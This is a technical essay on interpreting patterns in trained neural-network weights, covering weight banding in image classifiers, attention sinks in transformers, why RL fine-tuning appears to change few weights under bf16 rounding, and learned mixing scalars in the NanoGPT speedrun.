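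Ludwig Schubert noticed the stripes by accident and took them for a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) then investigated when they form, and reported them in the last convolutional layers of three widely used classifiers, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. The individual weights look normal, and the pattern stands out only because it is uniform across the whole layer. In a horizontal stripe, a neuron's weights change from the top of its patch to the bottom but hardly at all from left to right, so the neuron is sensitive to the vertical order of features.

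The colours of the stripes are harder to interpret than their direction. Voss and colleagues warn that a factor can combine channels with quite different roles, so two neurons with similar pictures may not respond to the same things.

### What global average pooling discards

Petrov and colleagues suspected global average pooling, a step that many classifiers apply after the last convolutional layer. To study it, they built a simplified network whose last convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 grid of numbers for each of 512 channels. Pooling replaces each grid with its average, which leaves 512 numbers. A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, then uses about half a million weights to turn them into 1,001 class scores. Without pooling, the layer would have 49 times as many inputs and need about 25 million weights.

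The average of a grid is the same wherever in the image the feature occurs. Suppose an image has only two cells, one above the other, and one channel detects sky while another detects grass. With sky above grass, the sky channel outputs (1, 0) from top to bottom and the grass channel outputs (0, 1). Turning the image upside down swaps these outputs, but both averages are still 0.5, so a classifier that receives only the averages cannot distinguish the two images.

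A neuron before the pooling step can preserve the difference between the upright and inverted images. If it adds the sky reading in the upper cell to the grass reading in the lower cell, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, it outputs 1 for the upright image and 0 for the inverted one. Averaging this neuron's output over many positions still shows that sky lay above grass somewhere, but not where. Its weights also differ between the top and bottom of its patch, as banded weights do.

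### Turning, removing and moving the stripes

The simplified network reliably produced stripes in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it. Petrov and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and then retrained it after changing either the images or the pooling. They repeated the two clearest interventions on the three common classifiers.

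| Network | Change | Stripes after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | None | Horizontal, in layer 5b |
| Simplified | Rotate all images by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| Simplified | Remove the pooling | None, but the network overfits |
| Simplified | Average along each row only | Gone from 5b, present in 5a, one layer earlier |
| InceptionV1 and ResNet50 | Rotate all images by 90 degrees | Vertical |
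| InceptionV1 and ResNet50 | Remove the pooling | None |
| VGG19 | Rotate all images by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| VGG19 | Remove the pooling | Still present |

Rotating the photographs is the cleanest of these experiments because it leaves the architecture, the loss and the number of weights unchanged. The stripes turned with the photographs, so their direction comes from the data. A software fault that treated rows differently from columns would have left them horizontal. Photographs usually show sky above ground and windows above wheels, but they are usually just as plausible when mirrored left to right.

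Removing the pooling gives the classifier access to every position, but its fully connected layer also becomes 49 times larger and the network overfits, fitting the training images much better than new ones. The stripes might have disappeared for either reason. AlexNet offers some support for the explanation based on position. It has no global average pooling, and the weights of its first fully connected layer vary strongly with vertical position. Training put the vertical information in the classifier itself, although AlexNet differs from the other networks in many other ways.

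Averaging along each row was meant to be a milder change, giving the classifier seven vertical positions per channel with only seven times as many weights. If the stripes merely compensated for vertical information lost in the final average, they should have disappeared. Instead, they appeared in layer 5a, which surprised Petrov and colleagues.

Global averaging can't be the only architectural cause of banding, because VGG19 also shows banding and, as originally designed, doesn't average over the whole grid. Its last pooling step takes the largest value in each small patch and passes a 7 × 7 grid to the fully connected layers. The banding remained even when that step was removed. Earlier pooling steps, which also blur position, may contribute.

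### Why "objective or side effect" is a false choice for the stripes

All these networks were trained to classify photographs, and none of the interventions changed that loss. The stripes in InceptionV1 are hard to attribute to the training objective or the architecture alone. The simplified network can lower the same loss without stripes, and pooling has no preferred direction, so it cannot explain why the stripes are horizontal. In the simplified network, horizontal stripes depend on both the pooling and photographs that have a consistent top and bottom.

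The effects of architecture and data depend on each other, so dividing the credit between them makes little sense. Rotating the images turns the stripes in the weights of a network that pools, but the simplified network without pooling has no stripes to turn. Training a network that pools on photographs rotated by random amounts would complete the comparison, because no direction in the data would be special. If the account is right, the layer should lose its common stripe direction.

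Petrov and colleagues also hypothesize that banding is a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. The two-cell example shows that such a mechanism is possible, but the interventions only establish what the stripes depend on, not whether they improve classification. The article says the rotation experiment shows that banding encodes useful information, but the experiment shows only that banding reflects the vertical structure of the data. A network could reflect this structure without benefiting from it.

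A direct test would be to train the network under a constraint that prevents stripes, such as giving every row of a filter the same weights, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The test would also need a control that applies the same constraint to columns, because any such constraint makes a network less flexible. Petrov and colleagues say it is unclear whether banding is good or bad. A network with a more efficient way to carry spatial information might be able to use the banded channels for something else.

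### Why attention has to go somewhere

The experiments on attention sinks go further, because some changed the loss and others gave the network another way to do what the pattern seems to do. In a transformer, each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) combines information from the current token and earlier ones. The head scores each available token by comparing its key with the current token's query, then adds up the tokens' value vectors in proportions that depend on the scores. In many heads, the first token receives most of the attention regardless of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. The head recomputes the proportions for every input, but it does so with trained query and key matrices.

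The proportions come from a function called softmax. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, token j receives

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Every proportion is positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Four tokens with a score of 0 each receive a quarter of the attention, and so do four tokens with a score of −10. Giving every token a low score therefore cannot switch a head off, since only the differences between scores affect the proportions.

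An attention head can contribute almost nothing if most of its attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. If the first token has a score of 5 and three other tokens have a score of 0, it receives about 98% of the attention. If its value vector is zero, the head's output is about 2% of what it would be without the first token.

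In general, let b be the first token's score and Z the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the other tokens. The sink multiplies the head's normal output by

Z / (Z + exp(b)) = σ(log Z − b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this identity for a related design, in which a learned constant replaces the first token's score. A sink with a zero value vector is thus mathematically equivalent to a gate, a multiplier that can turn the head's output down.

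### Removing the sum-to-one rule

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether softmax's normalisation causes sinks. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in the open model Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens. The first token also had unusually small value vectors, as the gate account requires.

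In small models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings, trained on 5 billion tokens, 18.18% of heads developed a sink with softmax. Replacing the exponential with a sigmoid and no longer dividing by the total reduced the share to 0.44% and slightly improved the validation loss, from 3.73 to 3.70. A sigmoid with the division restored gave 30.24%, which shows that removing the normalisation, not the exponential, caused the drop. At 1 billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

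Removing normalisation from attention can lower benchmark scores. In one set of benchmark comparisons at the same scale, *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) reports averages of 49.5% for sigmoid and 49.4% for softmax with one method of encoding word positions, but 48.3% for sigmoid and 50.6% for softmax with another.

The training data affect where the attention sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink stayed on the first token. When they randomised the first two tokens, it mostly moved to the second. They also gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra key, almost none had one on the first token, and the loss hardly changed. A model can therefore put surplus attention on a key added for that purpose as readily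 as on the first token.

Gu and colleagues conclude only that sinks stem "at least partially" from normalisation. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, shows exactly how sinks depend on normalisation in an artificial task. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and at every other position it must output zero. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model can get arbitrarily close to solving this task only by putting nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position.

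The proof works by contradiction. If a noticeable share of attention fell on ordinary tokens when the output should be zero, the model would have to map those tokens to values near zero. But then it couldn't output their average when the trigger appeared. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. With a ReLU in place of softmax, a head can give every token exactly zero attention, and one layer solves the task without a sink.

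Ran-Milo describes normalisation, rather than the structure of the task, as the fundamental driver of attention sinks. The comparison with ReLU isolates normalisation because the task stays the same. But the theorem also relies on the task, which requires the head to do nothing at some positions and output content at others. A softmax model that had to output the average at every position could spread its attention evenly over the ordinary tokens and would need no sink.

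### Giving the model a gate

If sinks act as gates, a model with a real gate should not need them, even if it keeps softmax. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each attention head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also fell, from 6.03 to 5.76.

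Their control experiments show that the gate removes the attention sinks only if it can close and depends on the input. A gate that could not go below 0.5, and so could never close, left the first token with 45.1% of the attention. A learned gate that ignored the input left it with 36.4%. Both still improved perplexity, to 5.90 and 5.92, so the better predictions do not come only from removing the sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate adds.

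Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Giving each head or channel an input-dependent gate reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to between 4.5% and 6.4%, while perplexity stayed about the same. The share remained above 40% with gates that didn't depend on the input. Sun and colleagues call sinks a "learned workaround" for the missing gate.

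Softmax is therefore not enough to produce strong sinks, since the gated models use it too. It produces them when switching heads off is useful to the model and it has no easier way to do so. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the optimiser's settings, the data, the loss and the normalisation all affect sinks. For example, in Gu and colleagues' small models, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%, but also made the loss worse.

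### The outlier activations that accompany sinks

Attention sinks often occur on the same tokens as extremely large activations in the residual stream. Conjecture studied outliers like these in Pythia but could not determine what purpose, if any, they serve. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add huge values to a few channels, the residual stream carries them forward, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

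In between, the normalisation layers turn these outliers into a nearly constant vector. In the standard architecture, this gives the first token a stable key that other tokens' queries can match, which helps form a sink. A model with different normalisation can form sinks without the outliers. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step at the end of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink barely changed, at 44.7%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

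### Forced by design and put to use

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that attention sinks must be useful because they are widespread and training produces them without explicit instruction. Gould and Lewontin's argument about spandrels is a warning against this inference, because a widespread feature can be a by-product with no use of its own. The paper's experiments are better evidence that trained models use their sinks.

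Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention blends the tokens' representations until they become hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, an open model, the change spread much further through the network if they left out the start token, which normally serves as the sink. They also examined a head in Gemma's first layer that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's value vector was the smallest and the apostrophe's was the largest, so the head changes a token's representation little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

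In another experiment, a small model was trained with a start token always in first position. Removing the token after training eliminated the attention sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the trained model depended on the token, but not that a model without a sink must perform badly. The test also gave the model a kind of input it had never seen in training. Gu and colleagues' models with sigmoid attention, which never developed strong sinks, reached about the same loss as their softmax models.

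A pattern can be both forced by design and put to use, but the design forces less than it may seem. Softmax requires a head's attention proportions to add up to 1 from the first training step, but it doesn't require them to collect on one token. In Gu and colleagues' standard run, these sinks only emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The architecture provides no direct way to switch a head off, so the model learns to do it indirectly, through a sink. The sink takes shape while it is becoming useful, unlike the spandrels of St Mark's, which were complete before any mosaicist arrived.

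Researchers disagree about what the switch is mainly for. If it prevents over-mixing, longer contexts should produce more sinks. Barbero and colleagues found this in models with about 120 million parameters, which had almost no sinks when trained on 128-token contexts but many when trained on longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with strong sinks also rose with model size, from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. However, Gu and colleagues compared five model families using a looser threshold and found a clear increase with size in only one.

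Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help certain heads concentrate on nearby words. In their 7-billion-parameter models, raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with a sink only from 42.1% to 46.0%. They then kept the architecture the same but changed the training objective to exclude predictions made with fewer than about 1,000 tokens of context. The share fell to 13.0% at the same perplexity. This is hard to reconcile with over-mixing as the main cause, because every prediction that counted toward the loss now had a long context. But the largest activations in that run were ten times as large as before, which the short-range account doesn't obviously predict. Varying the longest context and the earliest counted position together, in models of several sizes, would help separate the two explanations.

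## Why reinforcement learning seemed to change few weights

In 2025, researchers compared the weights of a range of public language models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had left most weights exactly the same, while supervised fine-tuning had changed nearly all of them. The researchers attributed the difference to reinforcement learning itself. Within nine months, three other groups had traced at least part of it to the number format and the learning rate, but they disagree about the rest.

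### The original finding

The measurements come from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They define the sparsity of an update as

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights)

and count a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most 0.00001. In ten models trained with reinforcement learning, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the figure was only 6–15%. One of the ten was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86.0% of its weights were unchanged.

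None of the developers had used a technique meant to keep updates sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore called the sparsity "intrinsic to RL training rather than a result of design artifacts". But they used "RL" broadly. Six of the ten models were trained with DPO and related methods, which learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers without sampling new ones during training.

They also tested whether training only the weights that changed would be enough. They trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, then repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, which, unlike DPO, samples new answers. The restricted models scored slightly higher than the full ones, with an average of 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO, and 72.2% against 69.8% on a maths benchmark for PRIME. The restricted and full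 models also ended with nearly the same weights. Under the usual tolerance, 94.0% matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all matched under a tolerance of 0.0001.

The scores show that the model can learn the task without moving the frozen weights. The match between the final weights is weaker evidence than it looks. The frozen weights had to match, because the full run also left them at their starting values. Both experiments used a learning rate of at most 0.0000005. If each step moves a weight by about that much, two runs from the same start must end up 200 full steps apart on a weight before it fails the looser test.

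Finally, Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their old values, and 20% ended up different. They inferred that most weights had received no gradient update, but checkpoints don't record gradients, and the inference later turned out to be wrong.

### When supervised fine-tuning is sparse too

Some results in the same paper do not fit a division between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model answers questions, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest through supervised fine-tuning. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a repeated version left 69.4% unchanged. DPO changed few weights when the model had already trained on similar data, but it left only 7–8% unchanged when the data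 were unfamiliar.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that a primary cause of sparsity is training on in-distribution data, meaning text the current model would be likely to produce. A model that samples its own answers during training always learns from such data, whereas supervised datasets often come from people or other models. Many reinforcement learning methods also penalize departures from the original model's outputs, but this penalty made little difference. With the penalty, 69.8% of weights were unchanged, compared with 68.8% without it.

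The paper claims both that the sparsity is intrinsic to reinforcement learning and that the source of the data determines it, but these claims contradict each other. The comparison also includes models from other developers, whose learning rates and training lengths may have differed along with their data.

Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs little change to learn from text it already finds likely. This explanation is incomplete because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so small gradients do not necessarily produce small steps. The data could still matter through the direction of the steps, which add up if an outside dataset keeps pushing a weight the same way and largely cancel if the gradient keeps changing sign.

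### How bf16 rounding hides small changes

The models in these comparisons store their weights in bf16. A bf16 number uses one bit for the sign, eight to select a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and seven to select a position within that range. Those seven bits give each range 128 evenly spaced numbers.

Between 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) and 2⁻⁵ (0.03125), the numbers that bf16 can hold are about 0.000122 apart. A weight of 0.02 is stored as about 0.02002, and the next number up is about 0.02014. With a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, an Adam step is also about 0.000003. Adding one step to 0.02002 gives 0.020023, which rounds back to 0.02002.

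The stored value changes only when the total passes the halfway point to the next number. That point is about 0.000061 away, which takes 21 steps in the same direction. A common rule of thumb puts the required change at 1/256 of the weight, which would be 0.000078 here, or about 26 steps. The exact fraction varies between 1/512 and 1/256, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two.

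If training keeps the weights only in bf16, rounding erases each small step, and the weight never moves. If training also keeps a copy in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, the steps accumulate there. The bf16 version then stays the same for 20 steps and jumps by 0.000122 on the 21st. Someone who compares only the bf16 versions before the jump will see no change, even though the gradient was non-zero at every step.

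Rounding may also explain an exception that Mukherjee and colleagues noticed. Almost all parts of the network had similar sparsity, but the weights of the normalisation layers hardly ever changed. Developers usually initialise these weights at 1, and the next bf16 number above 1 is 1.0078. A weight of 1 needs about 1,300 upward steps of 0.000003 before its stored value changes.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation by changing the number format. They wanted to know why models forget fewer old skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested sparse updates as a possible reason. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in float32, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. They report this result in a few sentences, without percentages.

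The amount of forgetting instead correlated with how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while one based on the total size of the weight changes explained 34%.

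### A tolerance that scales with the weight

The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is also too coarse for small weights. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next number and still count as unchanged. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat their measurements with tolerances down to 0.00000001. The share of weights counted as unchanged falls from 80.8% to 52.5% in one model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and from 96.0% to 71.8% in the model with the highest sparsity. In others it hardly changes. The appendix also lists a model with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged under the original tolerance, well below the published range for the ten main models.

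*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Leaving aside zero and extremely small values, any two different bf16 numbers differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same.

With this measure, reinforcement learning left between 36.3% and 91.7% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning come from versions of a model trained for unusually long, more than 3,000 steps. Public models therefore do show a difference between the two types of training, but it is smaller than it appeared in the first measurements.

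The two most closely matched models in the comparison both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on maths. They reached a similar level of maths performance, but supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%. The two models may have been trained with different learning rates or numbers of steps, so the cause of the difference remains open.

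Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate during reinforcement learning, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They don't give a figure for this test, but it agrees with the float32 result. More weights can cross the threshold in both cases, because finer spacing lowers the threshold and a higher learning rate makes the steps larger.

### One step and a whole run

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the gradients as well as the weights. They trained five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Most weights that look unchanged have therefore received gradients.

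The sizes of the weights explain much of why so few seemed to change. By the rule of thumb, a single step of 0.000003 can change only weights smaller than about 0.00077, and 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger than that. Keeping a float32 copy of the weights does not remove the effect, because the model still computes its answers with a bf16 version. In a test with such a copy, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same at each step.

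The learning-rate schedule provides another check. The learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of training. Sparsity started near 100%, fell to its lowest point when the learning rate reached its maximum, and recovered somewhat afterwards. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages, which need time to settle. They also found lower sparsity in runs with higher learning rates. Training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, which would explain why developers choose rates that produce sparse updates.

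These percentages cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, because they cover a single step.

| Source | Comparison | A weight counts as unchanged if | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Before and after training | its values differ by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Before and after training | its bf16 value is the same | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |
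| Miahi and Belilovsky | Before and after one step | its bf16 value is the same | About 99% | Not compared |

The same weights often change repeatedly. If a different 1% of the weights changed at each step, every weight would have changed after 100 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 97% of the weights still had the same value after 32 steps. In the PRIME run, about 7% of the weights differed between neighbouring checkpoints, but only 28% ever changed across all 21. Some of the weights that change repeatedly may be near a rounding boundary, where small steps can switch the stored value back and forth.

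The per-step figure is useful regardless of its cause. In large training systems, one group of machines updates the model and sends the new weights to another group, which uses them to generate answers. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the bf16 values that have changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduces each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines reconstruct the weights exactly.

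### How much the learning rate could explain

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone cannot explain the sparsity of a whole run. Their training software accumulates gradients and stores the optimiser's state in float32, so small updates should not vanish. They conclude that something must consistently direct the visible changes towards certain weights.

A simple calculation shows that this conclusion does not follow from sparsity alone. Suppose that each step moves a weight by the full learning rate in a random direction, and that a float32 copy adds up the steps. After n steps, the typical distance from the start is √n times the learning rate. One of Zhu and colleagues' set-ups uses a learning rate of 0.000001 and makes 1,200 updates, which gives a typical distance of about 0.000035. This is less than the 0.000061 that a weight of 0.02 needs. Treating the total distance as normally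 distributed gives the share of weights that would look unchanged:

| Learning rate | Weights of 0.01 | Weights of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.00001 | 7% | 14% |

Random steps at the lower learning rate produce sparsity in the range that Zhu and colleagues measured for reinforcement learning, while steps at ten times that rate produce sparsity in the range for supervised fine-tuning. The calculation does not distinguish between the two types of training or favour particular positions in the network. Miahi and Belilovsky note that developers typically use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning, so the difference in learning rate could account for much of the contrast in sparsity.

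Real gradients are not pure noise. If a weight moved in the same direction at all 1,200 updates, it would travel 0.0012 even at the lower rate, about 20 times the distance needed. Consistent gradients could therefore make updates dense at a low learning rate, which might be why DPO on unfamiliar data changed so many weights. The calculation is a baseline, and only results that depart from it can be evidence of a preference among weights.

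### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues propose that such a preference exists and comes from the pretrained model. In their theory, three stages, or gates, shape an update in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The KL anchor limits how far each step can change the model's outputs. The model learns from answers it has just produced, and training makes some of them more likely and others less so, which keeps the new model close to the old one. Many methods also restrict how much an answer's probability can change at once. If the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is at most K, the length of the step is at most about

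√(2K / μ)

where μ is a lower limit on how strongly the outputs respond to a change in any of the directions the step uses. The more sensitive the model is, the less the weights can move.

The pretrained model's geometry then determines which directions the update changes. A weight matrix stretches its input much more in some directions than in others. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing the directions it stretches most would disturb the outputs most, so an update with a limited effect on the outputs tends to use other directions. Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples has no comparable limit and can change the strong directions too.

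Reinforcement learning seemed to change few weights because bf16 rounding hides small updates. On this account, updates already tend to concentrate in certain parts of the network, and rounding exaggerates that tendency by hiding the smaller updates elsewhere.

Several measurements agree with the theory. After reinforcement learning, the strongest directions of the weight matrices had barely turned, and the matrices stretched inputs along those directions by almost the same amount as before. Supervised fine-tuning turned the directions much further, even when the comparison was between the pair of Qwen3-14B models with similar maths performance. The strongest directions also changed little in models trained to use tools or follow human preferences.

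However, the formal results only limit how far an update of a given size can turn the strong directions. The limit is the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring stretching factors, and it applies whatever produced the update. Reinforcement learning may turn these directions less simply because it changes the weights less. To show that it avoids them, researchers would need to compare its updates with supervised or random updates of equal size.

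Zhu and colleagues also examined individual weights. They approximated each matrix using only its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and weights of small magnitude more often. Rounding would produce the same pattern, because a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. When they excluded principal weights of small magnitude, the overlap between the remaining principal weights and the changed weights fell further, which rounding would also cause.

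In a more direct test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with only certain weights allowed to change. After 320 steps, training all the weights gave an average score of 57.4% on four maths benchmarks, training only the principal half gave 53.8%, and training only the other half gave 55.4%. After 500 steps, the scores were 58.6%, 55.4% and 56.9%. The principal half did worse than the other half both times, but by only about 1.5 points. Rounding could also contribute to this gap, if the principal half contained more large weights whose updates took longer to affect the bf16 model.

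Their adapter experiments are less exposed to this problem. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small added component, and PiSSA is a variant that starts this component from the strongest directions. PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA in reinforcement learning, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier. These results support the idea that the strongest directions are sensitive, and they don't depend on a count of changed bf16 values.

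### Why different runs change the same weights

The preference for certain positions is clearest when separate runs are compared. Zhu and colleagues took five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the query matrix of the 13th layer, the average was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. The other matrices in that layer gave similar results. Mukherjee and colleagues had also found more overlap than expected by chance between runs with different random seeds.

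The chance level is high because each run changes so many weights. Two runs that each change a random 60% of them have an expected overlap of 0.43. But this baseline assumes that all weights are equally easy to change, when rounding makes small weights easier to change than large ones. Suppose half of the weights are small and have a 90% chance of changing, while the other half are large and have a 30% chance. Each run still changes 60% of the weights, but the expected overlap rises to 0.60, even if the runs have nothing in common except their starting weights. A fair baseline would compare only weights of similar size.

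Maps of the changed weights show stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrix. Within a run, the stripes were visible by step 240 and remained at step 1,200. Scattered noise would not produce stripes, but rows with smaller weights might, so here too a comparison has to account for weight size before the stripes can count as evidence that the updates favored certain weights.

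To test whether the starting model causes the overlap, Zhu and colleagues altered the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its outputs. An attention head uses its value matrix to produce vectors and its output matrix to read them. If R is a rotation, they multiplied both matrices by R:

V′ = VR and O′ = OR

The head's output depends on the product V′O′ᵀ = VRRᵀOᵀ. Since RRᵀ is the identity for any rotation R, this product equals VOᵀ and the output stays the same. The attention heads in one layer were also reordered, with matching changes to all four matrices, which also preserves the outputs.

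They then trained the original and altered models and compared which positions had changed. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others. The positions of the changes therefore depend on how the starting model arranges its weights, not only on its architecture or the function it computes.

The experiment does not show which property of the arrangement matters. A rotation mixes many weights, so it also changes which individual weights are small and easy to alter in bf16. Reordering the heads moves weights to new positions, so a comparison by position could show little overlap even if training changed the same heads. The overlap would collapse whether it came from the geometry of the pretrained model or the size of its weights. Zhu and colleagues report that rotation removed the overlap in positions, but they do not report that it made the updates dense.

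### What would settle the dispute

The three later papers agree that low precision and small steps make updates look sparse, but differ on whether anything else is needed to explain the sparsity. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity in their experiments to bf16, while Miahi and Belilovsky attribute it to the combination of bf16, Adam and a low learning rate. Zhu and colleagues regard it as a sign that the pretrained model biases updates toward certain weights. These explanations are partly compatible, since such a bias could be real even if rounding accounts for most of the unchanged weights.

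Training in float32 could help separate the effect of rounding from a real preference for updating certain weights. Float32 values are more finely spaced than bf16 values, so nearly every weight changes, and researchers can map how far each one moved instead of whether it moved at all. If the stripes remain in that map, and weights of similar size move different distances in a consistent pattern, rounding did not create the preference. If the distances are roughly even, the pattern in the bf16 weights came mostly from the weights' sizes.

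Comparing the types of training requires the same model, optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and number format throughout. The comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues rely largely on public models, whose developers chose these settings for other purposes. A controlled experiment would compare supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and reinforcement learning. If all three left similar shares of weights unchanged, the learning rate would be the likely source of the original contrast. If only training on outside answers changed a large share of the weights, the source of the data would be a better explanation. There would be reason to attribute the difference to the reward only if reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers.

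## Reading intentions into learned mixing weights

A single weight in a large matrix rarely means much by itself. Some models also contain a few dozen learned scalars that each set how strongly the network mixes one signal into another. These look much easier to interpret because each one has a place in a short formula that the developer wrote. But a large scalar does not necessarily mean that the model needs more of that signal, and a negative one does not necessarily mean that the model is removing it.

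### A contest to train a small model quickly

The scalars in this section come mostly from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by the contestant Larry Dial (2025), gives its history. In early 2024, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28. Contestants cut this to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. The contest also has a medium track, with a larger model and a target loss of 2.92.

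*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses 19 of the records to test whether AI agents can reproduce them. The training scripts are public, so the training objective is known to be next-token prediction. But the contest adds a second kind of selection, because contestants decide which scalars to include, keeping those that save time, while gradient descent sets only their values. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns of survivorship bias in the speedrun, since failed ideas don't appear in the record.

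Dial found that training was slower with 56 or 72 scalars than with 64. He tentatively attributes this to the way the chips read memory, so the time saved may have nothing to do with language.

### One run, many scalars

The medium model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. At the start of each layer, it mixes the residual stream x with x0, the embedding that it looked up for the input token:

x = a·x + b·x0

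Every layer has its own a and b. Three more scalars control long-range connections from layer 2 to 11, 4 to 10, and 6 to 9. Each connection multiplies the earlier stream by a scalar λ and adds it to the later one.

In August 2025, Sebastian Müller, a contestant who publishes as snimu, trained this model and plotted all its scalars throughout training. He warned that "these are all from a single training run, so variations are possible."

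The three λ values started at 1 and ended at about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Müller halves the final values to get a "skip percentage" and concludes that the model skips its middle layers by 15–25% at each connection, and that they therefore contribute relatively little to the output. He adds that the middle layers could make up for this by producing larger outputs, but he didn't measure their size.

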